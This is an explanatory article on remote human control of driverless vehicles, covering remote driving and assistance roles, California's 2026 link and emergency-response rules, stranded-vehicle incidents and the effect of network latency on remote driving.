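# Remote human control of driverless vehicles as a safety measure

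## What a person outside a driverless vehicle can do

Driverless cars and trucks keep a data connection to people in operations centres, who can look through a vehicle's cameras, respond to queries from its software, order it to stop and, with some systems, steer it. Companies and regulators treat this remote role as a safety measure. How much it can contribute depends on what the person can do at a given moment and whether they are watching the vehicle at all.

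Remote staff usually guide a driverless car rather than drive it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes one of the company's robotaxis on a narrow, blocked street where a truck needed to pass. Waymo's cars do not ordinarily drive over private driveways, but guidance from a remote employee gave this one more room to let the truck through. Waymo was later one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff (Aurora et al., 2026), and its letter describes what appears to be the same scene. The car waited to follow the suggested route because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to cross it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the employee proposed that it rejoin the road, and it drove on. According to Waymo, the employee never steered or braked.

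### The system that drives

An automated driving system drove the car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016, defines this as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. That task covers everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears there and planning manoeuvres. A person who works a car's brakes from another state is therefore driving it. The task does not include choosing the destination, so a dispatcher who sends a car to a new address is not driving.

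Engineers build each system for particular roads, speeds, weather and hours, which together make up its operational design domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case at the edge of that domain. A vehicle reaches a construction site that its system cannot get through alone, calls a remote operator, drives through with the operator's help and then continues by itself.

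If no help comes, or if something breaks, the vehicle should end up in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not go on. Brettin and colleagues point out that a stop can still leave more risk than people would accept, for example when a car brakes in a straight line on a city street with another car close behind.

SAE International sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5, and only Levels 3 to 5 involve an automated driving system. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when it fails or reaches its limits. A Level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without that human, but only within its operational design domain. A Level 5 system would not be limited to such a domain. California issues driverless testing permits only for Level 4 and 5 vehicles.

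A vehicle's automation level can depend on how a remote person helps it. SAE International (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that has to pass something on the road. If a person drives it past remotely, the vehicle counts as Level 3, because it depends on a human to drive when the system cannot. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, it counts as Level 4.

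### Driving, assisting and monitoring

SAE International defines remote driving as the real-time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback when the system can no longer drive. Somebody who only works the brake in real time is therefore a remote driver. Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information or advice when its automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The industry best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) similarly describes guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote location, without direct control of the vehicle, and calls the situations that prompt a request "triggers".

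California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its own definitions of remote driver and remote assistant in 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* defines the remote driver almost exactly as SAE International does, but gives the remote assistant a wider role than SAE does. Besides giving advice, the assistant may alert the automated driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, and may give it revised goals or tasks. The assistant must also be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. The role therefore includes both advice the vehicle may refuse and an override, the stop command, that it must obey.

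California's list of definitions has no entry for remote monitoring. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, describe the remote monitor as an observer who follows the vehicle's behaviour in real time, has only indirect influence on it and cannot take over any of the driving. (Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.) The monitor may watch the road around the vehicle or diagnostic data, such as whether a door is open.

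*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes driving from assistance by where the human input enters the vehicle's software, not by whether the operator uses a steering wheel or a mouse. The software has stages that sense the surroundings, plan a movement and carry out the plan through steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if the input enters at the sensing stage ("that is a shadow, not an obstacle") or the planning stage ("go round on the left"), and driving if it goes directly to the controllers or actuators. An operator with a steering wheel could therefore still be assisting. For example, if the software cannot tell whether the vehicle may drive over a dark patch on the road, the operator could steer straight across it, and the software would use that input only as confirmation that the vehicle may cross.

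This criterion is useful because it can be checked against a vehicle's design, whatever the maker calls the remote operator's job. An outsider who sees only the control room therefore cannot tell whether a vehicle meets it.

The table compares the remote roles with that of the safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, watches the road and can take over immediately.

| Role | Who starts the intervention | Who moves the vehicle | Who has the last word | Does anyone watch continuously? |
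|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The safety driver, at any moment | The automated driving system, until the safety driver takes over | The safety driver | Yes, from inside the vehicle |
| Remote driver | The vehicle by request, or the remote driver; some trips are remote from start to finish | The remote driver | The remote driver, though software on board may block a dangerous input | Yes, for as long as the remote driving lasts |
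| Remote assistant | Usually the vehicle, by request; sometimes the assistant | The automated driving system | The automated driving system on advice; the assistant on a stop command, where one exists | Not as a rule |
| Remote monitor | The monitor, by raising an alarm or changing role | The automated driving system | The automated driving system, until somebody assists or drives | Yes, but perhaps only the vehicle's status |

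Two entries in the assistant's row need qualification. The first is that the driving system has the last word. A system that can refuse unsafe advice protects against one kind of human error, as it did with the cyclist, but it protects less well against advice that is harmless but wrong. Autoblog (2021) reported on a Waymo passenger trip in which the car requested help in a long work zone and the remote team gave it incorrect guidance. The car then had difficulty resuming its route, and a roadside crew had to finish the trip. Waymo maintained that the car had operated safely until the crew arrived, which may well be right.

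Shi and colleagues hold that a remote assistant need not monitor a vehicle that stays inside its operational design domain, since the automated driving system avoids collisions there. But they argue that the assistant must monitor the vehicle continuously when the assistant's input sends it somewhere it would not have gone by itself. If an assistant tells the software that an area is drivable, the software may disregard an object it had already detected, so its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the industry's usual assurance that the vehicle checks every suggestion for safety, because here the suggestion has changed the information the vehicle uses for that check.

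### Where the terms still disagree

People use different general terms for remote work on driverless vehicles, and the same term can cover different jobs. SAE International avoids "teleoperation", saying that the literature uses it inconsistently, but much of the research published since then uses it anyway. A United Nations discussion paper that Shi and colleagues review uses "remote management" for driving, monitoring and assistance, while another survey uses it only for work other than driving, such as dispatching and talking to passengers. California's umbrella term, "remote operations support", includes customer support and dispatching as well as remote driving. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers of remote staff but have the same number of people helping vehicles through traffic.

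Definitions also differ on how far the remote driver must be from the vehicle. SAE International allows remote drivers to sit inside it if they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls. Most other definitions put the remote driver outside, and the British Standards Institution's vocabulary (BSI, 2023) defines "remote" as beyond the operator's line of sight.

Surveys of the field often count monitoring as a third kind of remote operation, and Hans and Walter do the same. Shi and colleagues think it only makes sense as part of assisting or driving, because nobody can monitor effectively without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. Their argument has some merit, but treating monitoring as part of assistance makes it easy to assume that wherever there are assistants, there is also monitoring.

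The remote stop looks more like a safety measure than any other remote power, but it is the hardest to classify because sources disagree about whose job it is. Suppose an employee notices a defect in a driverless car and orders it to stop. California requires remote assistants to have this power. BSI excludes fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, so an urgent stop would not qualify. SAE International's definition of assistance covers only helping a trip to continue, which a stop does not do. A 2025 proposal by Wolf and co-workers, which Shi and colleagues discuss, creates a separate category of "remote intervention" for commands that override the system without sustained driving. Shi and colleagues would instead call the stop proactive remote assistance, meaning help that the human starts rather than the vehicle requests.

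### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss human control of machines often ask whether a human is "in the loop". The term comes from control engineering, where the loop is the cycle in which a controller measures the state of a process, acts on it and measures again. A person steering a car by hand is part of that cycle.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied supervisory control, which he came to define as an arrangement in which a computer closes the control loop by itself while a person gives it occasional instructions and continually receives information about what it is doing. In a 1978 report on undersea vehicles, Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At one step, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person stops it in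 time. At the last step, it does the whole job and may not inform the person.

The phrase "on the loop" became common through writing on military robots. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected that people would increasingly be on the loop rather than in it, monitoring how certain decisions were carried out. In 2012 Human Rights Watch defined three variants in *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human input. Human Rights Watch said a weapon should also count as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that there is effectively no human on the loop.

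Most of the argument about weapons does not apply to road vehicles, but the definitions do. A person on the loop must be able to override the machine and must also pay attention to it, since an operator who does not know what the machine is doing cannot tell when to override it. Sheridan's supervisor gives instructions only now and then but receives information continually, and the strict sense of "on the loop" depends on receiving that information.

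### Supervising and answering requests

A safety driver is on the loop in this sense. California expects the person in the test vehicle's seat to monitor the surroundings, supervise the system and be able to take over at any time. A remote driver is in the loop, including in Sheridan's older sense, because they close the control loop by hand.

Remote assistants are harder to classify because their role changes from minute to minute. Motional, a robotaxi developer, says in its letter to Markey that a vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls stops and sends a proposed plan to its remote centre, where an employee approves or replaces it. The employee is in the loop for that one decision, although the software can still keep the vehicle stopped. Waymo's arrangement is looser, because its cars keep working on the problem while they wait, and the vast majority of requests are resolved before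 anyone answers. An exchange typically lasts seconds. The employee then returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

Between requests, nobody in that pool is attending to the first car. Markey had compared remote assistants to the dispatchers who follow airline flights. Waymo rejected the comparison in its letter because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, while its assistants "do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles". Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to vehicles at will. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, writes that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

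A remote assistant who answers only on request is in the loop only while handling a question. The automated driving system triggers each request, so nobody is watching for when to step in, and the assistant is therefore not on the loop in the strict sense.

Everyday language obscures this. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes about 70 Waymo assistants as "overseeing" a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Nuro, another developer, refers in its letter to remote assistants who "supervise" vehicles. German law calls the equivalent person a technical supervisor, although Shi and colleagues explain that this person generally need not monitor the vehicle continuously and acts when the vehicle requests support. A reader could easily mistake any of these people for a supervisor in Sheridan's sense.

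California requires every assistant to be able to stop the vehicle, but this helps only if the assistant knows that the vehicle ought to stop. An assistant who is busy with another car, or waiting for the next request, has no way to know. California also requires companies that test without a driver to monitor their vehicles continuously. The California DMV requires a system and a process for monitoring the status and functionality of the vehicle and its communication link, but does not say that a person must look at the road. A car in perfect working order would pass this monitoring even while heading towards a hazard it had not recognised.

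On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. In this chronology, the employee became involved only after the vehicle had driven in and stopped, which shows that when help depends on a request, the human acts after the machine has made its mistake. A person watching the cameras might not have seen through the smoke either, so the case does not prove that supervision would have kept the vehicle out.

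The companies say they never meant remote staff to prevent such mistakes. Waymo states in its letter that requests for assistance are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance and that the automated driving system handles braking and evasive action itself. This design is coherent for a Level 4 vehicle, and it may be better than asking a tired person to stare at screens. It also means that the remote assistant cannot be the reason to trust the car between requests. A company that wanted a person on the loop would have to assign somebody to watch, as in the proactive assistance that Shi and colleagues describe, and give that person few enough vehicles to notice when one goes wrong.

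## The two-way link, and what the vehicle does when it fails

Every kind of remote help depends on the vehicle's data connection. In April 2026, the California DMV adopted new requirements for this connection in vehicles tested with nobody in the driver's seat. A company applying for a driverless testing permit must certify that it meets these requirements, which are in section 227.42(f) of the state's regulations.

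### What California requires of the link

The first clause requires the vehicle to have a link that lets it request and receive remote support and that reports its location and status. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the 2018 version required a link that reported the vehicle's location and status to a remote operator, but it did not mention requests for help. The department says the change is meant to clarify the link's purpose. The requirement guards against a car being stuck at an obstacle with no way to tell anyone.

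The clause sets no minimum quality for the link. Companies must separately describe the average and maximum latency (the time a signal takes between vehicle and assistant) and how they tested that their operations can cope with it, but that requirement sets no upper limit on latency. The word "status" is also vague, since a company could know that a car is stationary with its doors closed without knowing that it is blocking a fire station.

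The next clause requires vehicles designed to carry passengers to have two-way communication, so that remote staff can support them if something endangers them or other road users, or stops the vehicle from working as intended. In 2018 this applied only to failures of the vehicle. The 2026 wording adds "other conditions", which would presumably include a flooded street or a hostile crowd around a working car. The California DMV explains the clause as a way to support passengers, who have no driver to ask for help.

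Passengers, unlike emergency officials, get no guaranteed response time. The person who answers may also be unable to do much, since customer service staff count as remote support. A passenger who reports smoke needs someone who can stop the car or quickly find a colleague who can.

The third clause requires continuous monitoring of the vehicle's status and functioning, and of the link itself, using a redundant communications network, which has a second route in case the first fails. The 2018 rule already covered monitoring, but the department added the second route to reduce the risk of degraded communication and specified that monitoring must continue for as long as the vehicle is on public roads. Without these requirements, a company could lose contact with a car just when something went wrong with it. The clause does not specify how independent the two routes must be, although the second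 would help in a large outage only if it did not fail along with the first.

The requirement to plan for losing the link was new in 2026. A company must describe its backups and what the automated driving system can do by itself if the link fails or degrades. It must also describe how it will deal with a vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition, whether because of a network failure, a broken part or a remote employee's command. The department wants assurance that someone will support the stranded vehicle, and it intends to refer to the plan when it evaluates incidents.

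A company may design its cars to carry on, pull over or stop where they are when the link fails, provided it describes the arrangement. In its first draft, the department also asked for response times, the number of staff and their locations. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this information changes with operational needs, and the department dropped the request, keeping only the roles and responsibilities of the staff. It can still ask about particular incidents afterwards.

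The objection is partly fair, since a company will have different numbers of people on duty at noon and at three in the morning. But the department could have asked for a range of arrival times or a worst case. The adopted rule lets a company name the team that retrieves stranded cars without saying how long the team takes to arrive.

### Duties to police, fire and ambulance crews

Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) presented a separate law, AB 1777, as a way to standardise how companies communicate with emergency crews. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, the main reason for AB 1777 was a series of incidents in which vehicles stopped and did not move again. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority complained of unplanned stops that blocked lanes for minutes to hours.

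The duties took effect on 1 July 2026 and cover both testing and commercial service when nobody is in the vehicle to operate it. Under the enacted text (Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*), emergency officials have two ways to reach a company. One is a dedicated telephone line, which the company must staff whenever its vehicles are on public roads. The other is a voice device in the vehicle, for an officer standing next to it. Either way, the company must connect the official within 30 seconds to a remote human operator who has "situational awareness".

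The law does not define that phrase. In ordinary use it means knowing what is happening around the vehicle and what is likely to happen next. For the telephone line, the statute requires awareness of all the company's autonomous vehicles on public roads, which no one person could usefully have of a large fleet. In its own rule, the California DMV narrowed this to "the autonomous vehicle", meaning the one at issue. That is more realistic, but remote assistants do not normally watch a car between requests, so when the telephone rings they have to find the right vehicle, open its cameras and work out what they are looking at. The 30 seconds cover only the wait for an answer, not the time until the car moves.

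The operator must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because these options are joined by "or", a company could argue that the power to immobilise the vehicle satisfies the statute, even though that power doesn't help when a robotaxi has already stopped in front of an ambulance. Making the car move is harder for companies whose remote staff only give advice. If a firefighter wants the car to mount a kerb, the remote assistant can suggest it, but the automated driving system may not do it.

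Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area that vehicles must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. The California DMV's first draft required the vehicles themselves to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, but commenters pointed out that the statute does not say this, and the department changed its text to match. There is therefore no deadline for a car that is stuck in traffic inside the area or never receives the message.

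Some vehicles have an override system that lets a person on the spot move them. The company must train police and firefighters to use any such system and give them access to it in an emergency, so that they can immobilise or move the vehicle. The law does not mention ambulance crews here, although it includes them among the officials who can use the telephone line and the voice device.

The California DMV first proposed requiring an override in every vehicle. It dropped the proposal after commenters argued that vehicle equipment is a matter for the federal regulator, that some purpose-built vehicles have no manual controls, and that published instructions could help people misuse the system. Waymo's cars have a manual override, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, while the vehicles Zoox builds have no steering wheel that could serve as one. The committee was examining SB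 1246, a bill that as of May 2026 would have required an override in every commercial vehicle without a human driver. It noted that federal law might prevent a state from requiring this.

Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the statute's rules on voice devices and overrides, but the California DMV requires their makers to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.

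### From a lost connection to a stopped vehicle

When a driverless car loses its connection, a three-second dead spot and an hour-long outage begin the same way, so the designers have to decide how long the car waits before it treats the link as lost. If the wait is too short, the car will stop in underpasses. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a vehicle to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that takes it to a minimal risk condition. They include long interruptions of the radio link and short ones that the system cannot tolerate.

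When the link fails, the vehicle's response depends on who was driving. If the automated driving system was, it can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, because everything it needs to do so is on board. It could finish the trip, look for a quiet place to pull over or stop at once. Carrying on avoids blocking the street, but while the car drives without the link, nobody can stop it remotely or talk to its passengers.

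A lost link is harder to handle if a remote assistant was helping the car at the time. A car that was waiting for advice may go on waiting in whatever lane it is in. If the car was already acting on advice, the assistant can no longer see the result or do the monitoring that Shi and colleagues call for during some manoeuvres.

Brettin and colleagues point out that during remote driving, a disconnection, or a connection too poor to drive with, can count as a system failure because the remote driver no longer controls the vehicle. Software on board then has to stop the vehicle, and may be able to use all or part of the automated driving system to do so. But companies often use remote driving as a backup where the automated system cannot cope, and in that case the software has to stop the vehicle in conditions the automated system could not handle. The engineering standard J3016 gives stopping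 in lane as an example of what a vehicle might do as a last resort, which it calls failure mitigation and distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

The manoeuvre ends with the vehicle stopped in the traffic lane or beside it. For Level 3 vehicles, which normally have a person in the driver's seat, the California Highway Patrol's *Interaction with SAE Level 3 Autonomous Vehicles* tells officers to expect a slow stop in the lane with the hazard lights on. A more capable system may reach the shoulder or a parking space.

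Most rules on minimal risk manoeuvres cover little of what happens after the vehicle has stopped, which is Kröger and Brettin's focus. A remote operator has to find the stranded vehicle, establish why it stopped, check its condition and decide whether to leave it there, return it to traffic or let it "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities. European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a human to interact with the system before the vehicle resumes.

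This division of labour makes sense for most faults, but it works badly when the fault is the lost link. The operator relies mainly on the vehicle for information about its condition and surroundings, and would have to send permission to move over the failed connection. Unless the link comes back, somebody has to go to the car. Under Swiss rules, if the automated system cannot move the vehicle out of its minimal risk condition, only a driver who is physically present may do so.

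Kröger and Brettin followed five of their reasons for stopping through chains of yes-or-no questions to see how each situation would unfold, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases the vehicle could begin the stopping manoeuvre safely and complete it. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for, so they asked whether someone outside the vehicle should monitor it continuously. This thought exercise about privately owned cars shows that an automatic stop cannot be taken for granted, but it cannot show how often real vehicles would fail to stop.

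### When stopping is the danger

The risk that remains after a stop depends on the road. On a motorway, a car standing in a traffic lane is in the path of full-speed traffic, and Kröger and Brettin see a strong case for moving it to the shoulder or back into the flow. But moving it is also dangerous. A damaged car might swerve into the next lane and stop there, other drivers may have assumed it would stay still, and the operator could lose the connection halfway. In a city, the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles, so the collision risk is lower, but other people are more likely to need the space.

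Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, build their argument on that last problem. They observe that designers mostly treat safety as avoiding collisions, and a vehicle that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. This reasoning assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, but an ambulance on a narrow street may have no room to pass one, and a tram cannot steer around it.

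Tandon and colleagues' main example comes from Austin, Texas. After a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. First responders had to steer the robotaxi away by hand. The usual measure of safety, collisions, would not count this as a failure because the robotaxi hit nobody. Tandon and colleagues also cite San Francisco's transport agency, which reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in front of buses, light rail and streetcars. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, in one case on a ramp.

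Fire scenes combine both kinds of danger. The Zoox vehicle that drove into thick smoke in June 2026 and stopped there was at risk and was also standing where fire crews were working. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the following month the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. NHTSA mentioned vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes and vehicles that blocked ambulances and firefighters.

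These incidents show that a stopped vehicle is not always safe, but they show much less about how often stopping does harm. Tandon and colleagues list eleven cases, drawn from news reports, hearings and city documents, and call them a small sample. Some were not failed safety stops. One involved a delivery robot, and another a car that police pulled over because its headlights were off. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so eleven cases are too few to estimate a rate. However, San Francisco's transportation authority believed that people had reported only a fraction of the unplanned stops, since most reports concerned late-night hours when few people were on the streets to notice.

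California has begun to collect better figures. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization". They must state how long the vehicle stood there, what they tried before somebody moved it manually, whether it was on rail tracks, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and whether several of their vehicles were immobilised at once. But the definition covers only a vehicle that cannot continue in an active lane and must be retrieved or driven by somebody, on the spot or remotely. It therefore seems to leave out the cases that would be most useful for judging remote assistance, such as a car that holds up a fire engine for ten minutes and then drives on after remote advice.

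Tandon and colleagues propose vehicles that understand people on the street, along with better remote guidance. They cite a system that, under controlled conditions, recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. Smoke or a partly hidden officer could easily make it perform worse. Remote guidance would help with many of the incidents they list, but not with a car that had stopped because it lost its link. A car that understood an officer's wave would still respond in that situation.

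Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting where vehicles may drive. If stopping on a stretch of road would carry an unacceptable risk, that stretch should be left out of the operational design domain, even if the car can drive it well. This is the more cautious answer and probably the more restrictive one, since it could rule out bridges, tunnels and streets with tram lines. A milder version would let the car travel a little further before it stops, if the fault allows it.

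### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company funded by General Motors. The car stopped, but according to the California State Assembly, it then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

A human driver who had just felt that impact would very likely have got out to look before moving the car. A remote employee had little chance of doing the equivalent. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in four or five seconds. In that time, somebody in an operations centre would have had to notice an alert, open the camera views, realise that a person was under the car and get a stop command to it. The 30-second answering time that California now requires for calls from emergency officials would have been far too slow.

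Tandon and colleagues describe the crash differently. They write that the car classified its surroundings as unsafe and stopped suddenly, pinning the pedestrian under a tyre, and they count this as a case in which stopping made things worse. The Assembly blames the car's movement after the stop. The two accounts imply different fixes, but in both, the car's automatic response added to the injury the first driver had caused.

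A rule that a human must approve any movement after a stop, like the one in ISO 23793-1, might have held this car, depending on whether the first stop counted as the end of the manoeuvre or as a pause within it. A stricter rule would keep a car stationary after any collision with a person until somebody has looked. This is also risky, because the car may be standing in a live lane or on top of the person it has hit, and if the link is down, nobody can look remotely. The risk still seems worth taking when the alternative is to let the car move without anyone knowing what is underneath it.

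The crash ended Cruise's driverless service. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video of it before the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the company.

### One outage, many vehicles

The failures so far have each involved one car, and companies can prepare for those with spare equipment and a crew that drives out. A common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several parts that should have backed each other up, is more serious.

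Outages that affect both networks at once can greatly increase the time a car spends without a connection. Suppose, for illustration, that a car uses two networks and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, the car loses both 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each network's outages come from power cuts that hit both, and the rest are independent, the car has no connection about 0.11% of the time. That is more than ten times as long, although each network is as reliable as before.

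Kröger and Brettin take the remedy from nuclear power. Experience there has shown that adding more copies of a vital safety system makes its failure extremely unlikely only if the copies differ. An emergency power supply, for example, should have diesel generators of different designs. For a driverless car, subscriptions with two mobile operators provide little diversity if both operators use the same mast, electricity supply or cable, or if both routes end in the same operations centre. California's rule calls for a redundant network but does not mention diversity.

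The larger difficulty is that all the cars in a fleet depend on the same link. If one car loses its connection, the remote staff can send somebody to it and stay in contact with the others. If a network fails across a city, or an attacker disables the company's servers, the staff lose contact with every car at once. Each car then does what its designers decided it should do without a link. Stopping immediately is cautious for a single car, but if the whole fleet does it, the city has hundreds of obstructions at once and the company has far too few people to fetch them. If the cars carry on instead, hundreds are driving with nobody able to advise or stop them. A plan that covers only a single car will miss that the best behaviour for one car may be wrong for a fleet.

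On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action. Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation; one emergency dispatcher's call to the company was on hold for 53 minutes. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile network, the cars would have lost remote help when many of them had stopped at once and most needed it. A power cut could realistically do this, because mobile masts need electricity too.

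An earlier case looks more like a shared technical fault. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not clear the road. That many cars are very unlikely to break down independently in the same place at the same time. Tandon and colleagues, who cite a city filing, do not give the cause, so the incident does not prove a network failure.

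A widespread outage would also make most of the duties under AB 1777 ineffective. An operator might still answer the telephone within 30 seconds, but would have no current picture from the car and no way to move it. The voice device in the vehicle would probably not work. A company could send a geofencing instruction within the required two minutes without any car receiving it. An override that a police officer or firefighter can use by hand would still work, but California requires access to one only if the manufacturer has chosen to fit it.

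SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 after further amendments, addresses part of this. According to Legal 500, companies will have to notify local governments of systemwide failures and provide "local incident technicians" who respond in person. A technician who can reach a stranded car and move it by hand doesn't need its connection to work, but a few crews would take a long time to clear several hundred vehicles. Most of the law's requirements take effect on 1 July 2028.

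## Driving from a distance compared with driving from the seat

A remote driver depends on the link for every movement of the car. Even when the link works well, the video reaches the driver late, and each command takes effect later than it would with the driver on board. Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla said that its staff may take over the driving, and then only at low speed. Vay, by contrast, has its staff drive cars remotely through ordinary traffic in Las Vegas. It also operates in Germany, which has drawn up a separate ordinance for remote driving.

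### One braking command around the circuit

When a child steps out in front of a remotely driven car, a camera records the scene and an onboard computer compresses the pictures so that a mobile connection can carry them. The network sends them to the operations centre, where a second computer decompresses them and displays them on a screen. Only then can the driver notice the child, decide to brake and press the pedal. The workstation turns the pedal's position into a command, the network carries it back, and the car's controller applies the brakes. The driver sees the car slow down only after new pictures have made the same trip.

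Remote drivers and drivers in the seat both need time to notice a hazard, decide and move a foot, and the brakes take equally long to act. Remote driving adds the time needed to capture, compress, send and display the video, and to send the command back. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) describes two delays, τv for the video to reach the driver and τc for the command to reach the car. A command given at time t responds to a picture taken at t − τv and takes effect at t + τc. When the car brakes, it is therefore responding to a scene that is τv + τc old, plus the driver's reaction time. For a driver in the seat, both delays are practically zero.

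The video delay can be much longer than the command delay. In the tests described in *Design, Implementation, and Empirical Validation of a Framework for Remote Car Driving*, a joystick command took about 32 milliseconds (ms) to reach a Toyota Prius over a British 4G network. The video delay averaged 563 ms at a low resolution and 648 ms at a higher one. The experimenters concluded that it would have to fall below 250 ms for real-time driving.

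A faster network would remove only part of the video delay. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites a system in which video took 150 to 200 ms to get from camera to screen. Using 4G instead of a cable accounted for a median of only 36 ms of that. Cameras, compression and displays cause much of the rest.

The car can also be slow to carry out a command. In the road tests of *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the car's steering lagged behind the remote driver's wheel by up to 750 ms. The response depended more on the car's steering system than on the network, so a company that quotes only its network latency would leave out the steering system's delay. The experimenters considered the car safe only below 20 km/h.

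### What the remote driver sees, hears and feels

Besides the delay, remote driving differs in what the driver can see. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the workstation that Vay uses in Las Vegas, which has a steering wheel, pedals and three screens showing the views to the left, front and right. Cameras can cover places that a seated driver would have to turn round to see. But a remote driver cannot lean forward to look past a parked van, as a seated driver can, because leaning does not change the view on a screen.

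Depth is harder to judge on a flat screen because both eyes receive the same picture. Hans and Adamy add that an unusual camera position can make an object's size or distance hard to judge. Vay's software compensates by drawing the car's expected path on the picture, with a one-metre margin on either side, so the driver can see whether the car will clear an open door.

A seated driver also feels how hard the car is braking, through the pedal and their body. A remote driver has to read this from a display of acceleration forces, which takes attention away from the road. Sound is easier to replace, because microphones outside the car pick up traffic noise and send it to the driver's headphones.

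No equipment can expose a remote driver to the crash risk that a seated driver faces. If a remote driver misjudges a gap, passengers and people in the street may get hurt, but the driver will not. Some remote drivers might take more risks for that reason, though distance could also help them stay calm in an emergency. Simulator studies cannot settle the question because nobody is in danger in any of their conditions.

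### How far the car travels during the delay

The distance a car covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the length of the delay:

distance = speed × time

During a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travels about 1.3 m at 10 mph, 4.0 m at 30 mph and 8.7 m at 65 mph. If the driver takes one second to react, the car travels another 13.4 m at 30 mph, whether the driver is remote or in the seat.

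An extra four metres of stopping distance can make a large difference in an emergency. Suppose two cars travelling at 30 mph brake hard for the same obstacle, each losing 7 m/s of speed every second, but one starts braking 0.3 seconds later. The delayed car is still doing about 17 mph when it reaches the point where the first car stopped. If both cars start at 10 mph, the delayed car passes that point at nearly its full speed, because it has barely begun to brake. A low speed therefore does not always prevent the collision, but it makes the collision much milder, since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed.

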